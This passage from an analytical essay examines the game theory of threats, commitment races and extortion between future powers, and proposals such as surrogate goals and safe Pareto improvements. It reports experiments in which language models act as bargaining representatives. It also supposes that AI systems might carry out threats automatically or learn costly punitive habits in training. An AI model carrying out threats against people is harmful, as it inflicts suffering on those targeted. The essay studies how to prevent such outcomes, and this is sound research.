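| Target refuses | Target loses 10, threatener loses 2 | Nothing changes |

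The bottom left cell assumes that the threatener carries out the threat. But once the target has refused, doing so only lowers the threatener's payoff by 2. A target who expects the threatener to notice this will refuse, and a threatener who foresees the refusal will not make the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a threatener can escape this problem. People can gain bargaining power by giving up some of their own freedom. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A threatener who visibly can't back down puts the same pressure on the other side.

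Advanced AI could make such commitments easier. A ruler could hand the decision to a system that would carry out the threat automatically, and let the target inspect its code. Clifton points out that people today mostly can't use the law to bind themselves this way. A court will not normally agree to lock someone up for failing to carry out a threat. Openness between rivals might help or hurt. A country that watches another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, but being watched also gives the other country more reason to build one, because a hidden device is less useful as a threat.

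The mathematician John Nash showed in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) how threats affect a bargain even if nobody carries them out. Suppose two powers can share 10 units if they agree and get nothing if they don't. In Nash's solution, each side receives what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of their combined gain from agreeing, so they get 5 each. Now suppose one side commits itself to a punishment that would leave it with −2 and the other side with −10 if they don't agree. Agreeing would then gain them 22 in total, or 11 each, so the threatener ends up with 9 and the target with 1.

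Nobody suffers the punishment in this model, because both sides know all the payoffs and can see that agreeing is better. The threat only moves resources from one side to the other. Threats cause suffering directly only if the bargaining goes wrong.

### Why threateners carry out threats

A threatener often cannot tell which targets will refuse. Some refuse because they think the threat is a bluff, and others because they have sworn never to give in. If the threatener has already bound itself to carry out the threat, every misjudgement leads to suffering that both sides wanted to avoid.

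Commitments can also clash. Each side gains by committing first, so both may rush to do it, which Clifton calls a commitment race. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a player who holds firm while the other backs down gains 1, and the other loses 1. If both hold firm, each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each player independently holds firm 10% of the time, because at that rate holding firm and backing down have the same expected payoff. Both then hold firm 1% of the time, so even players who are rational by the usual standard will occasionally end up in disaster.

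Reputation gives a threatener another reason to follow through. The loss of 2 may be worth taking if it persuades later targets to give in. Suppose a threatener expects to face ten more targets, and carrying out one threat cuts the share who refuse by ten percentage points. With the payoffs in the table, the threatener gains 0.7 per target, or 7 in total. A target who expects many threats has a similar reason to build a reputation for refusing. When a threatener and a target both act to protect their reputations, the result is again the worst outcome.

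People also punish others at a loss to themselves for reasons unrelated to strategy. In experiments with the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Many people reject unfair offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money. Clifton notes that this amounts to carrying out a threat that also harms the person who made it, and suggests that AI systems might behave similarly if humans direct them or if they learn such habits in training.

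### When threatening pays

Suppose a threatener gains g from each target who gives in and loses c each time it carries out a threat. It cannot tell in advance which targets will refuse, and it always carries out the threat against those who do. If a share q of targets refuse, its average gain per threat is (1 − q)g − qc, which is positive when q is less than g/(g + c).

With Clifton's payoffs, g is 5 and c is 2, so threatening pays as long as fewer than about 71% of targets refuse.

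| Share of targets who refuse | Threatener's average gain per threat | Threats carried out per 100 potential targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.25 | 25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50 |
| 70% | 0.1 | 70 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0, since threatening no longer pays |

Suffering is therefore greatest when many targets refuse, but slightly too few to make threats unprofitable. If every target gives in, threateners take a great deal but have no reason to carry out their threats, and if nearly every target refuses, nobody makes threats.

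If technology made suffering easier to create, threats would be harder to deter. If c fell from 2 to 0.1, threats would be worthwhile until 98% of targets refused. The payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured how often powerful actors would refuse. The example also leaves out retaliation, which can make threatening a strong rival far more dangerous than threatening a weak one.

### From one power to many

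A single dominant power has no rival to threaten, so this source of suffering can arise only when there are at least two powers. As with wars that start out of fear, averaging across powers does not remove it, because neither side has to be cruel. Clifton calls a single dominant actor "prima facie" preferable for avoiding conflict, at least once that actor has become dominant, but doubts that a full analysis would be so simple.

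Whether adding powers beyond two increases the suffering from threats depends on what limits the threats. If each of n powers could make one threat of a fixed size against every other, there would be n(n − 1) possible threats, which is 2 with two powers, 90 with ten and 9,900 with a hundred. But creating suffering uses resources, and a hundred small powers have no more resources in total than two large ones. If each power devoted the same fraction of its resources to carrying out threats, total suffering would be the same with two powers as with a hundred. This seems the better assumption for threats on an astronomical scale. The number of pairs may matter more for small threats that take few resources, because these are limited by the number of opportunities.

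Adding humane powers could make threats more profitable. If ten powers all abhor torture, a single threat to torture one group of people puts pressure on all ten, and the threatener might collect ten ransoms while risking only one punishment. But there would also be more bystanders who could join together to punish the threatener, so adding powers could either encourage or discourage threats overall.

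Even a small amount of suffering from threats could change the comparison with a singleton. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of cruelty, one ruler and a hundred both cause an expected 1% of the maximum possible harm if harm is proportional to power. If carried-out threats add 0.5% in the divided world, its total rises to 1.5%, and someone who wants to minimize expected suffering should prefer the singleton. If harm instead grows with the square of power, a hundred rulers cause only 0.02% without threats, and division is better unless threats add more than 0.98%.

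Threats could also affect how bad the worst outcomes are. A hundred small powers are unlikely to all carry out threats at once unless they belong to a few hostile alliances. But two powers that each held half the world could devote a large part of the world's resources to punishing each other after a single failed negotiation.

### How much value could threats destroy?

Threats are one of the main reasons trade might not lead to the mostly great future that Forethought hopes for. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, most of the future's value could be lost even with only a small fraction of resources going into carrying out threats.

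Suppose a fraction s of all resources goes into carrying out threats, everyone uses the rest perfectly, and each unit spent on harm counts k times as much as a unit spent on good. The future then has 1 − s − ks of its possible value. If k is 1, the harm cancels all the good when half of all resources go into carrying out threats. If k is 10, about 9% is enough, and 5% would destroy more than half of the possible value.

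Suffering may matter more than happiness or take fewer resources to produce, as already mentioned, but harm could also weigh more for another reason. On some moral views, there is a limit to how much good things can add but none to how much bad things can subtract, so a growing civilization eventually gains nothing from more happiness while each new victim still makes things worse. The future would probably still be close to ideal if harm had no such extra weight and the limit applied only after adding good and bad together.

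Threats could also do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to use threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. In the worked example, a world where everybody gives in looks peaceful, but its most ruthless members steadily grow richer. If they are also cruel, they will have more power to hurt people later.

Forethought does not estimate what share of resources would go into threats, and says it has not studied the question in depth. Researchers have published little about it, partly because spreading knowledge of it might make threats more likely. The argument best supports putting some resources into prevention, since most of the moral views Forethought considers are sensitive to threats.

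### Fanatics' threats and promises

People are more likely to believe a threat from someone who seems to want to carry it out. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that this gives fanatics extra bargaining power. A hateful fanatic who threatens to start a world war is easier to believe than a friendly prime minister who makes the same threat. If more targets give in as a result, fanatics will gain more from each threat and have to carry out fewer of them.

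But fanatics' promises are less credible than their threats, and a threat works only if the target also believes the promise implied in it. As Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966), someone who says "stop or I'll shoot" must also convince the other person that stopping will prevent the shot. Suppose a target thinks a fanatic has a chance r of inflicting the harm even after getting what it wants. With Clifton's payoffs, the target loses 5 + 10r on average by giving in and 10 by refusing, so it should refuse if r is above 50%. The essay gives the example of the Soviet Union, which had reason to distrust a fanatic's promises because Nazi Germany invaded it in 1941 despite their non-aggression pact.

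A fanatic who thinks the victims deserve to suffer may also see carrying out the threat as a benefit. The cost c is then negative, so the fanatic gains from threatening however many targets refuse. Only the prospect of retaliation could deter such a person, and even that might fail against someone who expects to be rewarded after death. The historical evidence is limited to a few striking cases, but the logic seems sound, so one fanatic could be more dangerous than several opportunists.

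### Refusing, bargaining and law

The simplest response is that targets should never give in. If threateners knew that everyone would refuse, those who threaten only for gain would stop. But refusing mostly protects other people. A target who already faces a credible threat loses 5 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so targets have to commit to refusing before they are threatened. Persuading only some more targets to refuse could also be worse than persuading none. In the worked example, raising the share who refuse from 50% to 70% increases the number of threats carried out by 40%, and the benefit appears only above 71%.

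A policy of refusing to give in to threats also makes threateners worse off. Baumann warns that they might punish anyone who adopts such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same. He does not rule out these policies, but would rather have other protections in place first.

Clifton suggests a more flexible kind of commitment. Each side could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular division of what they are fighting over, rather than demanding all of it. If both choose the same division, they share the prize and nobody has to carry out a threat. But if one side considers an equal split fair and the other insists on 60%, their commitments still clash. The two sides could instead commit to a longer procedure with offers and counteroffers, which would be less likely to fail over a small disagreement.

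Countries reduce extortion at home by making it a crime. If half of all targets refuse, the threatener in the example gains 1.5 on average, so a court that caught one threatener in ten would need to impose a penalty worth more than 15. Nobody can reliably impose such penalties between great powers. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. Powers that expected to profit from threats would have little reason to join. A system strong enough to make them obey would act as a singleton on this one issue, like the enforcer of a universal ban on torture.

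### Giving threateners a harmless target

Baumann proposes making threats harmless instead of preventing them. In his example, Alice wants to stay alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore adopts a "surrogate goal" of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide. Practically nobody makes such spheres, so the goal does not interfere with the rest of her life. But if she cares about it enough, Bob can threaten to make a sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, he makes a useless sphere and she survives.

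People cannot easily choose what to care about, although Baumann wonders whether anger over burned flags works a little like a surrogate goal for a country's real interests. It may be easier to design AI systems to care about a surrogate goal. In Clifton's version, the target appoints a representative that cares about the surrogate goal and gives in exactly as often as the target would have. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal lowers the threatener's payoff by 1.9 instead of 2, so the threatener slightly prefers to target it. If the representative refuses half of all threats, the target's average loss per threat falls from 7.5 to 2.5, all of it from the times when the representative gives in.

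So extortion still works, and ruthless powers can still enrich themselves. The method also has several requirements that are hard to meet:

- The threatener has to believe that the representative really cares about the surrogate goal. If it suspects a trick, it will threaten the original goal instead.
- The surrogate goal has to be about as attractive to threaten as the original. If it is less attractive, threateners will ignore it, and if it is much more attractive, there will be more threats.
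- Targets who share a concern need matching surrogate goals. If ten humane powers each chose a different one, a threatener could put pressure on all ten at once only by threatening real suffering.

The requirement of equal attractiveness is particularly hard to meet because targets know so little about threateners. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example because of how third parties would react. Suppose half of all threateners would lose 2 units by carrying out a threat against the original goal and the other half would lose only 1. If carrying out a threat against the surrogate meant losing 1.9, only the first half would prefer to threaten it. If it meant losing 0.9, both halves would, but the first half would then benefit from making threats until 85% of targets refused,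 instead of 71% with the original goal.

Alice could also end up adopting an endless series of surrogate goals, because once she truly cares about spheres, she has a reason to adopt another surrogate to protect them. If threats against each new goal took 0.1 units less effort to carry out than threats against the last, they would take no effort after twenty rounds. Baumann suggests that Alice could prevent this by committing not to change her goals again, but is not sure this solution is satisfactory.

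### Tests with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They knew of no earlier experiments on this. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model represents. In one, a dishonest company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in equally often in both versions.

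The researchers compared a written instruction, fine-tuning (extra training on examples), and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, the model translates that threat into the ordinary one it replaces. It then responds to the translation in a fresh conversation that does not mention surrogate goals, so it cannot know that the real threat is harmless. The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model to do the translation.

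Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure came close to the desired behaviour, and the written instruction did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for ordinary reasons, such as a fire, the procedure changed the models' decisions by no more than about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. One model, GPT-3.5, often refused to do the translation and gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

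In early trials, the models' ordinary responses to threats were also unpredictable. Some models seemed never to give in, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the instructions before they could test surrogate goals.

The results show that a language model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, at least when it has only two possible answers. No threatener in the experiment had a choice, so we can't conclude that threateners would choose the harmless threat. The models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. Newer ones would probably find the translation easier, but they might also be better at realizing that the threat is harmless. A representative that stopped giving in for that reason would no longer deflect threats.

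### Changing the game for both sides

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called a "safe Pareto improvement" in 2022, a change to the rules of a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. Such a change is useful when rivals cannot agree on what would otherwise happen. In Chicken, for example, neither driver will accept a compromise if each is sure that the other will swerve.

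*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player loses 9 if both dare and gains 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gains 5 and the other gains 1. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and let the papers decide what they do. They then use side payments and an extra option to move every payoff halfway toward 5, so that −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, and 3 becomes 4. Because this halves every difference between payoffs, each player has the same reasons to dare as before. If both write "dare", they draw lots and crash only five times in twelve.

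Another version avoids the crash altogether. The players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If that happens, they choose a safe outcome worth 6 in total and hand over the 24, which leaves each of them with −9, as if they had crashed. They keep whatever the outsider paid for the contract. Replacing suffering with a financial loss is appealing, but the outsider profits when the others clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider cannot influence the players. A third great power could often influence them, and might have a reason to provoke the clash.

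*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related method for agents that act through computer programs. It adds a step called "renegotiation". When the two sides' original programs would have clashed, this step replaces the result with one that is better for both.

All these agreements require commitments that each side can trust, and the technology that makes such commitments possible could also make threats more credible. The two sides also have to choose among several possible improvements, each of which may favour one side. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size, side payments made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make agreeing on one harder because the players had more to argue over. A fanatic who regards any agreement with an enemy as betrayal might reject all of these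 agreements.

### Would a singleton be free of threats?

A singleton can defeat anyone who challenges its supremacy, but people inside it could still take hostages, start rebellions or threaten to sabotage something valuable. A humane world government would be a tempting target because it would control nearly everything a threatener might want. Clifton lists hostage-taking and extortion rackets among the cases researchers should study to learn how threats work.

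The threatener's resources would usually limit such threats. Rebels with a thousandth of the world's resources could cause terrible suffering, but less than a rival with half of them could. A singleton would also expect to face many threateners over time, which would give it a strong reason to build a reputation for refusing. No foreign government could shelter the people who threatened it. A faction that controlled the army or the most powerful AI systems would be more dangerous, but if the government could no longer overrule that faction, the world would no longer be a singleton.

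The larger exception is that a singleton can threaten its own subjects. Political terror follows the same logic as the worked example, except that the victims can hardly retaliate and the ruler loses little by punishing them. If a tyrant threatened a billion people and only 1% refused to obey, ten million would suffer the punishment. Cruel rulers in a divided world would do this too, so it is not a special disadvantage of a singleton. But unification removes only the threats that rival powers make against each other, and under a cruel ruler those might be a small part of the total.

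An attempt at unification could provoke threats as well as war. A power about to lose its independence forever would have little time left to use its bargaining strength and might make desperate commitments to stop its rival. The leading power would have a strong reason not to give in, because victory would be worth so much. Both sides would then be unusually likely to hold firm, and in Clifton's version of Chicken, each side loses 10 when both do.
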